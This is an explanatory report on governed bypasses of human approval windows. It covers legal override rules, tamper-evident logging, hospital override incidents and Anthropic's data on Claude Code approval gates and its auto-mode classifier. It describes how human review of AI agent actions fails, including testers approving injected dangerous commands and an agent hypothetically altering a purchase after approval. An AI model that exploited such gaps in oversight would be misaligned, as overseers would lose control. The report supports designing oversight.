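NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has a comparable rule for computer security. Control AC-3(10), "audited override", lets people bypass an automated access restriction, for example when a patient's life is in danger and the doctor on duty lacks permission to open the file. The organisation has to define in advance the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it, and the system records each override. But the organisation chooses how to word the conditions, so "any operational need" would formally satisfy the control.

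### The parts of a governed bypass

The table compares the rules on eight points. "None" means the rule itself doesn't cover the point, although other laws or local procedures may.

| Part | AI Act, Article 5(3) | Nuclear, 50.54(x) and (y) | Pilot, 91.3 | IEC 61511 | NIST AC-3(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named ground | Justified urgency | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate permitted action apparent | In-flight emergency needing immediate action | Testing, repair or similar need, after hazard analysis | Conditions the organisation defines |
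| Named authority | Police, then a judge or independent authority | Senior operator or higher | Pilot in command | Whoever the site authorises | Roles the organisation defines |
| Narrow scope | Minimum necessary use | Reasonable action | Extent the emergency requires | The disabled safety function | Access restrictions only |
| Time limit | 24 hours to apply, none for the use | None in hours | None in hours | Maximum duration | None |
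| Substitute protection | Safeguards under national law | None | None | Other measures that reduce the risk | None |
| Prompt notice | The request itself | One hour | None | Operators know of the bypass | None |
| Later review | Judge or independent authority | NRC, with a written report in 60 days | FAA may request a report | Log available for review | Log available for review |
| Consequence of a failed review | Stop and delete | Enforcement if unreasonable | None | None | None |

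No rule is strong in every part. The AI Act has the clearest consequence but sets no fixed limit on how long the use may last. Only the chemical industry's standard sets both a maximum duration and a replacement for the missing safeguard. The nuclear rule requires the fastest notice to an outsider, though the NRC can't veto an action the crew has already taken.

Phrases such as "reasonable action" and "to the extent required" work because a trained person interprets them during the emergency. Fraud software can't do that, so a company that lets software start a bypass needs to define them in numbers. A senior operator approves one action just before the crew takes it, but the head of the fraud desk would approve a whole class of blocks months in advance, without seeing any of the cases. Her approval therefore needs tighter limits than the operator's.

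The payment company's policy might let the software block withdrawals without waiting for a review when a shop's balance is falling so fast that the loss during the review would exceed $1,500. The head of the fraud desk approves the rule and is responsible for it. The software may block only withdrawals, so shops can still take payments, and it may do this to at most 20 shops an hour. A reviewer gets a message as soon as a block begins, and the block expires after two hours unless a reviewer extends it. Someone outside the fraud desk examines the case by the end of the next working day, and if the block was unjustified, the company compensates the shopkeeper. If more than one block in five is unjustified, the company suspends the rule until it has been revised.

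Leaving out one part can make the others ineffective. Without the hourly cap, a faulty update could meet every other condition and still block 4,000 shops at once. The cap and the two-hour expiry together limit this to about 40 shops at a time, unless reviewers extend some of the blocks. Without the final consequence, the outside reviewer could find the same mistake every week and have no power to stop it.

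### A right to pause the algorithm

The same parts are useful when the exception gives people more control instead of less. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a right to interrupt software that runs city services, such as traffic signals, electricity supply and the heating of public buildings. Any resident could request a pause, but only certain people could order one.

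| Level | Who may order the pause | Ground | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| 2 | Municipal controller | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | Civic board with community members | Harm is serious, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

An engineer can pause the algorithm before she has full evidence if immediate harm is plausible, but only briefly. A board can impose a long pause, but it has to deliberate first, give public notice and require a plan to fix the problem. The city must test in advance the fallback that replaces the algorithm during a pause, to make sure it is safe. For traffic signals, the fallback is a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle.

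Mushkani tested the idea in simulations with synthetic data. In one, a shortage forced a city to cut some electricity. Relative to demand, the usual controller cut power to customers with medical or accessibility needs at 5.6 times the rate for other customers. The fallback reduced that ratio to 0.69 with the same total cut, so other customers bore more than a proportional share. In another simulation, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while average vehicle delay rose by six seconds.

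These results support the fallbacks more than the procedure for ordering them. The written policy in Mushkani's design requires a controller or board to decide on the two longer pauses, but the software switches to the fallback as soon as a measure crosses its threshold, without waiting for a decision. The simulations therefore can't show whether a board would act quickly enough or choose well.

The proposal also leaves open whether the algorithm resumes by itself when the time runs out or somebody must approve its return. It sets no limit on repeated pauses, so an engineer who could renew a four-hour stop six times a day could keep the algorithm off indefinitely without ever facing the board. Mushkani acknowledges that real deployments would need protection against strategic overrides. A bypass that expires after two hours needs the same protection, because otherwise the fraud desk could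 start it again.

### What a later review can repair

Several of these rules replace prior approval with later review. The reviewer has more time and usually more evidence, and nobody has to wait for her during the emergency. But she can only reverse or compensate for harm that prior approval might have prevented.

Whether review should come before or after a suspension depends on how much of the harm can be repaired. Suppose a reviewer working before the suspension catches 60% of the fraud software's mistakes and prevents all the harm from those. A later reviewer, with a full day for each case, catches 90%. If reinstatement and compensation repair 80% of the harm from the mistakes caught, later review removes 72% of the total harm, compared with 60% for prior review, even without counting the harm from delaying suspensions. If many shops have closed for good by then and the company can repair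 only 30%, later review removes just 27%. The two methods remove the same amount of harm when two-thirds of it is repairable.

Some harm cannot be repaired. In the railway station example, suppose the cameras had scanned 100,000 people before the judge refused approval, and had wrongly matched one in 10,000. The police would have to delete the ten false matches, but some of the people matched might already have missed a train or been searched in public, and deleting the records would not erase the officers' memories. Similarly, a later review of a nuclear crew's actions can't undo a release of radioactive material. The argument for letting the crew act first is that waiting could also cause irreversible harm. The review then serves mainly to improve the procedures and discourage careless use of the exception.

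How well review discourages misuse depends on the chance of detection. If the company reviews a random 10% of bypasses, an employee who makes one unjustified bypass has a 90% chance of avoiding review. If she makes ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be reviewed. Sampling can therefore detect repeated misuse, which may be enough for withdrawal blocks that staff can lift within minutes. For actions that nobody can undo, the company should review every case.

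Knowing the outcome can also distort a later judgement. If the police ask a judge for approval beforehand, she has only their reasons to go on, but if they ask after the cameras have found a kidnapped child, refusing will feel perverse, however weak the reasons were at the start. A bad outcome can likewise make a sensible decision look wrong. Denton's account of the nuclear rule has a partial remedy, which is to ask whether the action was reasonable in the circumstances of the emergency. This works only if someone recorded what the crew knew at the time.

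### Who should carry out the review

The person who invoked a bypass has an interest in finding that it was justified. Even if she is honest, she may repeat her original mistake, because she is likely to read the evidence the same way again. She should explain what she saw and why she acted, since nobody else may know, but someone else should choose which cases to examine and decide whether she was right.

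US nuclear regulations apply this principle to whole programmes. Under 10 CFR 50.54, the people who review a plant's emergency preparedness programme must have no direct responsibility for running that programme, and those who review its security plans must also be independent of the security managers. The plant must normally hold these reviews every 12 months, or after significant changes, and cover every element at least once every 24 months. The findings go to both plant and corporate management, so a local manager can't easily suppress them. These requirements don't cover individual emergency departures, but reviewing those departures raises the same conflict of interest.

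The need for independent review is also a reason to keep the outside regulator out of the original decision. If an NRC official had agreed to a departure during the emergency, the NRC would later be reviewing its own judgement. The AI Act avoids this problem in urgent cases because the police act alone and the judge considers the matter only afterwards.

When software starts the bypass, the people who approved the rule and set its thresholds are the ones with an interest in the result. The engineer who chose the $1,500 trigger shouldn't decide whether it was too low. The company also shouldn't leave the review to another copy of the fraud model, which would probably accept the same false signals that caused the mistake.

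## What records of bypass must contain and what they reveal

A later review of a bypass depends on records made at the time. If the payment company's log contains only "account suspended, 10:30", an outsider can't tell whether the fraud reviewer agreed with the suspension, overlooked it or never received the notice. To judge the case, the outsider needs to know what each person could see and do while the outcome could still be changed.

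### What to write down

The table gives sample entries for two cases. In the first, the reviewer answers too late to stop a suspension. In the second, software blocks withdrawals immediately, under the rule that allows this when the loss during a review would exceed $1,500.

| Entry | Suspension with a late answer | Block without a window |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Suspend shop 4417 at 10:30 | Block withdrawals from shop 2960 at 02:14 |
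| Notice sent, delivered, opened | 10:00, 10:03, 10:20 | 02:14, 02:14, 02:31 |
| What the screen showed | Fraud score of 98%, "unusual sales pattern", countdown to 10:30 | Balance down $1,500 in ten minutes, "block active" |
| Who could stop it | Duty reviewer, until 10:28 | Nobody beforehand; the night reviewer could lift it |
| Answer | "Cancel" at 10:30 | "Lift" at 02:40 |
| Default | Suspend | Block expires at 04:14 |
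| Ground and authority for bypass | None needed | Expected loss of $2,250 in a 15-minute review; rule approved by the head of the fraud desk on 3 March |
| Outcome | Honest shop closed until noon | Withdrawals blocked for 26 minutes |
| Later review | Answer missed the cut-off | Justified on the evidence at the time; the owner was refunding customers |

The first record shows that the reviewer pressed the button ten minutes after opening the message, and that her countdown ran two minutes past the real cut-off. The company should therefore correct the countdown before it considers retraining her. If the record gave only the times of the notice and the answer, she would appear to have taken half an hour to respond.

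The company has to save the screen as she saw it, because the shop's data and the page design may change before anyone reviews the case. The company can log when she opened the message but not when she understood it, so "opened" is a more accurate label than "read".

Some of this information has to exist before any case arises. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name a reviewer, state her power to decide, specify what event should make her intervene, explain how to escalate a case, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

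### One approval for one transaction

A record of an approval is misleading if the system then does something else. Tsipursky's *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* describes a hypothetical employee who approves an AI agent's purchase of machinery after a face scan confirms who she is. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan still proves that the right person approved a purchase, but not the revised one. The problem is topical because Oracle's plans of 28 October would let companies require such scans for sensitive actions by agents.

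Tsipursky's remedy is to tie the approval to the transaction as displayed and to cancel it if the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially. One way to build this uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes if any detail of the data changes:

1. The system generates the approval screen from the transaction data and calculates a hash of the same data.
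2. When the employee approves, the system stores the hash with her identity, an expiry time and a serial number that works only once.
3. Just before acting, the system calculates the hash of the transaction it is about to carry out. It proceeds only if the two hashes match, the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used the serial number.

The new quantity would produce a different hash, so the system would send the employee a new request. A trivial change, such as a different courier reference, would also trigger a new request if the hash included it. The designers have to decide which details the hash includes, and they can treat some as limits instead of exact values. An approval for "up to $40,000" would still cover the purchase if the price fell.

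The single-use number prevents repetition. If an approval for a $5,000 payment could be reused all afternoon, a faulty agent could send the payment ten times under that one genuine approval. The expiry time also limits how much the facts can change between approval and action. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example. But with a very short limit, every delay at the bank would produce another request, and people read requests less carefully when they get more of them.

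### Protection against later changes

People may want to alter records that embarrass them. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* suggests that companies ask whether their logs can survive tampering. Hashes can help here too, if each new entry includes the hash of the previous one. If a manager later changes "opened 10:20" to "opened 10:05", the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

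A manager with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash to hide the change. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside auditor each day, the recalculated log will not match the auditor's copy. The company can also let staff and software add entries but not edit them, so any correction appears as a new entry with its own author and date.

None of this ensures that anyone made an entry, or that the entry was true when made. A more detailed log would do more harm if it leaked, so Tsipursky recommends against automatically keeping raw face images, and wants security and business managers to agree beforehand on how long to keep records and who can read them.

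### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act leaves the exact fields open for most systems. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
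- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

These fields would record which two officers confirmed a match, but not what they saw or how long they looked at it. Officers who spent three seconds on each of 200 matches could still produce a log that met the requirement.

Companies that provide high-risk systems and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the duty on providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces the duty on users. Six months may be too short for a person who discovers the harm late or takes a year to find a lawyer.

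Article 26 adds record-keeping duties for police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face. They must generally request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, twice the limit for live cameras. They must also document each use in the police file and report every year on their use of such systems.

The amendment of July 2026 also postponed these logging duties, to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Older guides, including Help Net Security's, still give August 2026. None of the three articles specifies how to protect logs from alteration.

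*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures to meet the logging duties into five types: missing events, missing fields, retention for less than six months, manual or partial logging, and logs not linked to a system version. It traces most of these failures to decisions designers made before the system was in use. It makes the operator's identity a mandatory field for every high-risk system, which goes further than the text of Article 12. The link to the version is easy to neglect but essential for reviewing a bypass. If the payment company raises its trigger from $1,500 to $3,000 in June, an auditor reviewing a block from May needs the old rule.

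### Four measurements and an alarm

Good records of single cases can also show how the whole arrangement is working. Three of the most useful measurements are simple fractions:

bypass rate = bypasses ÷ actions that normally have a window

unanswered share = windows that expire without an answer ÷ windows opened

unjustified share = bypasses that reviewers find unjustified ÷ bypasses reviewed

An organisation can lower its bypass rate without changing anything else by moving actions into a pre-authorised envelope, because the rate covers only actions that "normally have a window". It should therefore also report the number of actions in the envelope. The share of bypasses judged unjustified means little if the people who carried out the bypasses also choose which ones to review.

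The fourth measurement is the distribution of response times. Late answers suggest that the window is too short or the workload too heavy, and very early answers suggest that nobody is reading the cases. If a fraud case takes four minutes to review and 30% of approvals arrive within two seconds of opening, the average response time could still look acceptable even though those approvals involved no real review.

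A bypass rate always varies by chance, so managers need to know how large a rise should worry them. Suppose the company expects one bypass per 1,000 actions and handles 2,000 actions a week. It then expects λ = 2 bypasses a week. If bypasses are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k of them:

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k ÷ k!

The chances of nine or more bypasses in a week add up to about 0.0002, so a week like that is very unlikely to be chance. A lower alarm threshold catches problems sooner but produces more false alarms.

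| Alarm sounds at | Chance in a normal week | False alarms with weekly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.3% | Almost three a year |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | About one a year |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | One in about four years |
| 9 or more | 0.02% | One in about 80 years |

A weekly alarm is poor at detecting a moderate rise. If the true rate doubles to two per 1,000, an alarm set at seven has an 11% chance of sounding in any given week. At the original rate, the company would expect 20 bypasses over ten weeks. A ten-week alarm set at 33 would sound by chance about as rarely as the weekly one, but it would detect a doubled rate almost nine times in ten. The company can use the weekly alarm to detect sudden surges and the ten-week alarm to detect gradual change.

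The calculation fails if one event causes several bypasses. A network fault that cuts off all the reviewers might produce nine in an hour, and the company should count those as one incident. Too few bypasses can also be a warning. If two are expected each week, the chance of five weeks without any is less than 1 in 20,000, so it's more likely that people have stopped logging them.

When an alarm shows that the bypass rate has risen, employees may be abusing the exception, or the normal window may be so badly designed that they can't do their jobs without it. Knowing who made each bypass helps distinguish the two. If one employee made 40 of the month's 60 bypasses, her manager should look at her cases first. If 30 employees made two each, the window is the more likely cause.

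### Emergency access in Norwegian hospitals

Hospitals in central Norway gave their staff basic rights to open electronic patient records. An employee who needed a record outside those rights could extend her own access immediately and give a reason, and an administrator could later check whether the access was justified. The designers of this "break-glass" access intended it for unusual situations, but when Røstad and Edsberg examined the access logs for *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), they found its use "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

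In one month, staff extended their access more than 295,000 times. About 43% of the 12,258 users did so, opening the records of roughly 54% of the 99,352 patients. Spending one minute on each case would take nearly 5,000 hours, so the hospitals would have needed about 30 full-time auditors. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could audit the log for misuse because it was too large and too many of the stated reasons were uninformative.

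So many people used the exception that the main fault was probably in the normal rules, which gave staff too little access for ordinary care. That doesn't rule out abuse. If one access in 1,000 came from someone looking up a neighbour, there would have been about 295 intrusions that month, and an auditor who checked 1,000 entries at random would expect to find one.

Røstad and Edsberg used the more informative reasons to work out what access staff needed. A stricter warning or a longer form would have slowed treatment without correcting the rules. In his doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad accepts that clinicians must be able to bypass the controls in an emergency but recommends fitting normal access to the process of care. For example, referring a patient to a ward could automatically give its staff access to her record. The remaining exceptions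 might then be few enough to audit.

### The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt

Many American hospitals keep medicines in automated cabinets. Normally a pharmacist checks a doctor's order before a nurse can take out the drug, so this check is an approval gate. An override lets the nurse skip it. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, the policy allowed overrides when a delay would harm the patient.

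On 26 December 2017, a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative, for a 75-year-old patient who was claustrophobic and anxious about a scan. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, later investigated, and ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, on a physician's website, reproduces parts of its report. According to the drug cabinet's log, someone entered the order at 2:47 p.m. and the pharmacy verified it at 2:49. At 2:59, a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, used the override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. She injected it and left. Staff later found the patient unresponsive, and she died the next day.

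The pharmacist had approved the right drug ten minutes before the override, so the nurse didn't need to bypass pharmacist approval. She couldn't find Versed because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam, according to a University of Florida case summary (2022). She chose the override and, while talking to a new colleague, typed "VE" and selected the first drug that appeared. She told investigators that she had read the mixing instructions on the vial without checking the name again.

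The hospital hadn't created the exception for cases like this. Without the sedative, staff would have postponed the scan, and that delay wouldn't justify skipping a safety check. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, adds that she ignored or didn't notice several warnings on the vial and the cabinet's screen.

But the cabinet was also badly designed. It didn't connect the brand name that nurses used with the name on the order, and it offered a paralysing drug to someone looking for a sedative after only two letters were typed. A rule requiring five letters would have separated "VERSE" from "VECUR". The University of Florida mentions trial testimony that the hospital had technical problems with its cabinets in 2017 but had resolved them weeks before the death. Even if that's right, staff who had learned to use the override during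 that time might well have kept the habit.

The records contained enough information to prevent the death. At 2:59, the cabinet released a high-risk drug that no doctor had ordered for this patient, while the verified order for Versed was still waiting. Software that compared the two could have alerted a pharmacist immediately. The nurse estimated that she took five minutes or less to reach the scanning department, and she then had to identify the patient and prepare the injection, so a phone call might have reached her in time. Instead, investigators used the log only afterward, to reconstruct what had happened.

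The case also shows why a record has to define each time it contains. The order is marked 3:00 p.m., which might be when the dose was due. An investigator who took this for the time of the order would conclude that the nurse had removed a drug before the doctor prescribed anything. CMS interviewed the nurse on 5 November 2018, more than ten months after the death. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the crucial entries by then.

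Later safety guidance has focused on the override itself. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, reports that similar errors have continued. Limiting overrides is sensible for paralysing drugs, but it could delay treatment in an emergency if nurses still have trouble finding medicines the normal way.

### Coding agents and automatic approval

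Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, originally asked for the user's approval by default before editing a file or running a command that could change something. Users could turn this requirement off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

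Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The company concludes that laws requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its data support only part of it. An interruption is an emergency stop, not a response window, so it comes too late if the agent has just deleted a database. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A higher interruption rate therefore shows that users were paying attention, but not that they were catching dangerous actions.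 Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also have set harder tasks, and that new users approve each step partly because the default settings require it.

Six months later, the company published evidence that the original gate worked badly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to run a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The approval rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users' rejection of 39% of the agent's plans is more informative, because it suggests that they did read requests when there was something to decide.

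Anthropic then tested the gate directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The fraud desk's window needed a catch rate of at least 25% to break even, so a reviewer who caught this few mistakes there would not justify it. However, these testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better.

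An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It approves or blocks each action, and the system returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the classifier resists hidden malicious instructions.

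Users who turned off the gate were mostly reacting to its design. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, and the product offered a way to stop them. In Anthropic's earlier sample of almost a million actions by many kinds of agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A gate for only such actions would ask about eight times per 1,000 actions, few enough that users might read each request. That sample came from a different product, and an AI model classified the actions, so the true proportion for coding could be higher. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

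Auto mode is closer to a governed bypass than skipping every check is, because the classifier replaces the human and the limits are fixed in advance. But an organisation that uses it should log which actions the classifier approved and which a person approved. If both appear as "approved", an investigator may blame an employee for a command that she never saw.

### The moral crumple zone

Records that help an organisation fix its response windows can also help it blame the person who acted within them. An investigation can easily stop at the name in an entry such as "approved by R. Smith, 10:12". Madeleine Clare Elish called the named person's position the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, the human in a complex automated system "bears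 the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

The same column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. An engineer who got 90 changes an hour would have 40 seconds to review each. If one failed, her signature would be on it, but the decision to give her 90 an hour might not be recorded anywhere.

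The Vanderbilt case fits Elish's description only in part. A jury convicted the nurse in March 2022, as Patient Safety Solutions' *A Healthcare Worker's Worst Fear* (2022) recounts. According to AORN, she was convicted of two felonies, lost her licence and received three years' probation. Unlike a reviewer who has two seconds to act, she had a real chance to prevent the death, because the drug's name was on the vial in her hand. But her conviction did not correct two failings that CMS found at the hospital: its medication policies gave no guidance on monitoring patients after an injection, and it had failed to report the death to the state as the law required.

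ECRI's *ISMP calls for a system based response to errors not criminal prosecution* presents the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' objection to the charges. ECRI argues that prosecution makes people hide mistakes and does not prevent them. The evidence in this case partly supports this argument. Nobody had entered the vecuronium in the patient's medical record, and the account of how the nurse typed "VE" while talking to a colleague came from her own interview. Someone who expected a criminal charge might not have given that account, and investigators would then have learned less about the cabinet. By her account, the nurse also told the doctor about the mistake as soon as she learned of it, and the argument would be weaker if she had tried to hide it.

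Punishment can also make routine data less reliable. If managers discipline reviewers for approving cases within two seconds, some will open a case, wait a minute and approve it without reading it. The response times would look better, but the company would lose its best sign that reviewers weren't reading the cases.

To show whether a reviewer had a real chance to act, a record needs to describe her circumstances as well as her answer:

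- the earliest time at which the system could have sent notice, when it did, and the point of no return
- how long similar reviews take when there is no deadline
- how many other cases were open, and how many she had already decided during that shift
- relevant facts that the company held but her screen didn't show
- whether the stop control worked, and when somebody last tested it
- her instructions and targets, and any earlier complaints about them

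An entry that reads "no response, account suspended" makes the reviewer look negligent, whether or not she had time to respond. If the notice arrived at 10:24 for a 10:28 cut-off and a review takes 15 minutes, no reviewer could have finished in time. If it arrived at 10:03 and she had no other cases but never opened it, she had enough time, and the company can fairly ask why she didn't use it.

The company holds nearly all of this evidence and may prefer to blame a reviewer rather than admit that it set an impossible deadline. The reviewer should therefore be able to see the entries about her and add her own account while she still remembers the case. An outside copy of the log also protects her if the company later changes or deletes its own.

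## Why the pause is missing from rules, tests and data

Response windows may be underrepresented in rules, tests and data. The main general laws on automated decisions require human oversight without specifying how much time it needs, though several older rules for particular industries do specify it. Because of how scores and logs usually work, tests may give systems no credit for waiting, and data may not show what waiting prevented. The closest studies count oversight policies, instruction files for AI agents, and public incidents, but not response windows, so they don't show how often response windows are missing.

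### What the rules specify

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Someone subject to such a decision can often ask for a human to intervene, but only afterwards. The article sets no time for review before a decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a breach of the article to an €825 million fine against Uber.

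Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The oversight measures have to match the risk, but the article doesn't specify how long overseers should have to respond. Overseers can reverse an output after it has taken effect, so a provider might argue that its system complies without a response window.

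The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) explains that the framework gives organisations aims and responsibilities but no rules that software could apply while it runs. A company could therefore follow the framework and still deploy an agent without meaningful controls. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent needs human approval to spend more than €5,000, but the company sets that threshold itself. Koch relied partly on public summaries of the standards and doesn't claim to prove that they contain no such rules.

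The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, comes closer to describing a window in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes "human involvement" during a decision from "human intervention", a form of appeal that a person can request after a solely automated decision. According to a summary on the legal directory Chambers, human involvement counts only if someone can influence the decision before it takes effect. This requirement does not specify how long the window should last.

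UK law has also shifted towards review after the decision. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The guidance may still change, because the ICO called it "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, has a clearer default. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the output. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

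This is an approval gate, so it can protect the worker without a deadline. But the law doesn't set a minimum review time. A manager who had to review 300 cases in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each, too little time to interview a witness.

The table compares these rules with four from earlier examples. "None" means the provision doesn't specify the point, although another law or a local policy may.

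| Rule | Window length | Default without an answer | Grounds for bypass or exemption | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | None | None | Contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent | None |
| AI Act Article 14 | None | None | Some police, migration, border and asylum uses can skip the two-person check | None, but Article 12 requires logs |
| NIST framework, as Koch describes it | None | None | None | Left to the organisation |
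| UK draft guidance, definitions only | Before the decision takes effect, with no length | None | Solely automated decisions allowed with safeguards | Information for the person affected |
| California SB 947 | None | Employer may not use the output | Some union agreements and federal aviation or defence work | Notice to the worker that a human corroborated the output |
| UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds | Car makes a minimum-risk manoeuvre | Severe failure or imminent collision | Timestamped events |
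| Medicaid notice rules | At least 10 days | Benefits end or fall | Listed exceptions, and 5 days for probable fraud | Notice to the beneficiary |
| US nuclear emergency rule | None | Licence limits still apply | Immediate need to protect the public | Report within an hour, then in writing |
| AI Act Article 5(3) | None for the judge's answer | No use without approval | Justified urgency, with a request within 24 hours | Request with reasons |

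The two rules that set a fixed length for the pause each cover one kind of action, so regulators can study how long drivers take to respond, or how long people need to request a hearing. Article 14 covers systems as different as exam marking and border control. A single number could not suit them all, since even the two fixed lengths in the table differ by a factor of 86,400.

That probably explains why general laws contain no number, though lawmakers aren't known to have argued this. It doesn't explain why those laws don't require each organisation to choose its own. A law could require a company to measure how long its reviewers need, set the window accordingly, and record both.

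Regulators recognise that timing matters. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, warned in a 2025 resolution that oversight is unlikely to be effective if people can seek a remedy only after they have felt the effects of a decision (quoted in *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer, 2026). However, review that comes before a decision takes effect can still be too short, for example if the reviewer has only half a second.

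### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned controversial US risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Green read each one for its central principle of human oversight and sorted them into three groups:

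- 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means
- 14 emphasise that a person must have discretion
- seven require human input to be "meaningful"

Green argues that the word "solely" creates a loophole, because almost any human involvement exempts a decision from the restriction, at least on a literal reading. An agency could hire someone to click "approve" after two seconds. Twelve of the laws in this group give people a right to human intervention after a decision, but many people won't know about that right or have the means to use it.

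The documents that call for "meaningful" input are meant to close the loophole, but Green found that none of them defines the term precisely. They suggest that reviewers should have the authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on its output. They don't list time, although reviewers need it to consider all the information. The vagueness may have practical effects, as the ICO's (2026) draft assessment of its guidance mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

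The survey is limited as evidence about response windows. Green found the documents through searches, academic work and news reports, so the proportions may not represent policies in general. Nearly a quarter of the documents concern the US risk assessment tools. The survey includes the 2021 proposal for the AI Act but not the final law. Most importantly, Green classified the documents by principle and didn't count how many set a time limit.

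### Audits of instructions for AI agents

A more recent audit, *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026), evaluated 34 AGENTS.md files, in which programmers give instructions to AI coding agents. It reported that 37% of the evaluations fell below a threshold for completeness. This figure is easily misunderstood because the paper calls the files "governance files", though they aren't laws or company policies.

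In April 2026, Zietsman searched the code-sharing site GitHub and kept substantial, recently updated files. Three AI models scored each file from 0 to 1 on five measures: whether it defined success, gave criteria for judging the work, set limits on the agent's task, distinguished types of data, and required a check before anyone accepted the output. The average total was 2.81 out of 5.

None of the five points concerns time. The last is closest to an approval gate and had the highest average score, 0.70. But the check was typically an automated test of the code, so a file could score well on it without involving a person. The 37% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many agents lack a response window.

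It is also a shaky measure of completeness. Claude put half the files below the threshold, while Gemini put only 15% there. The scoring instructions treat a total below 3 as incomplete, but the results use a cutoff of 2.5. The paper discloses that the highest-scoring file was Zietsman's own and says the models weren't told who wrote it. They might still have given a higher score to a file whose author shared the framework's criteria for a good one.

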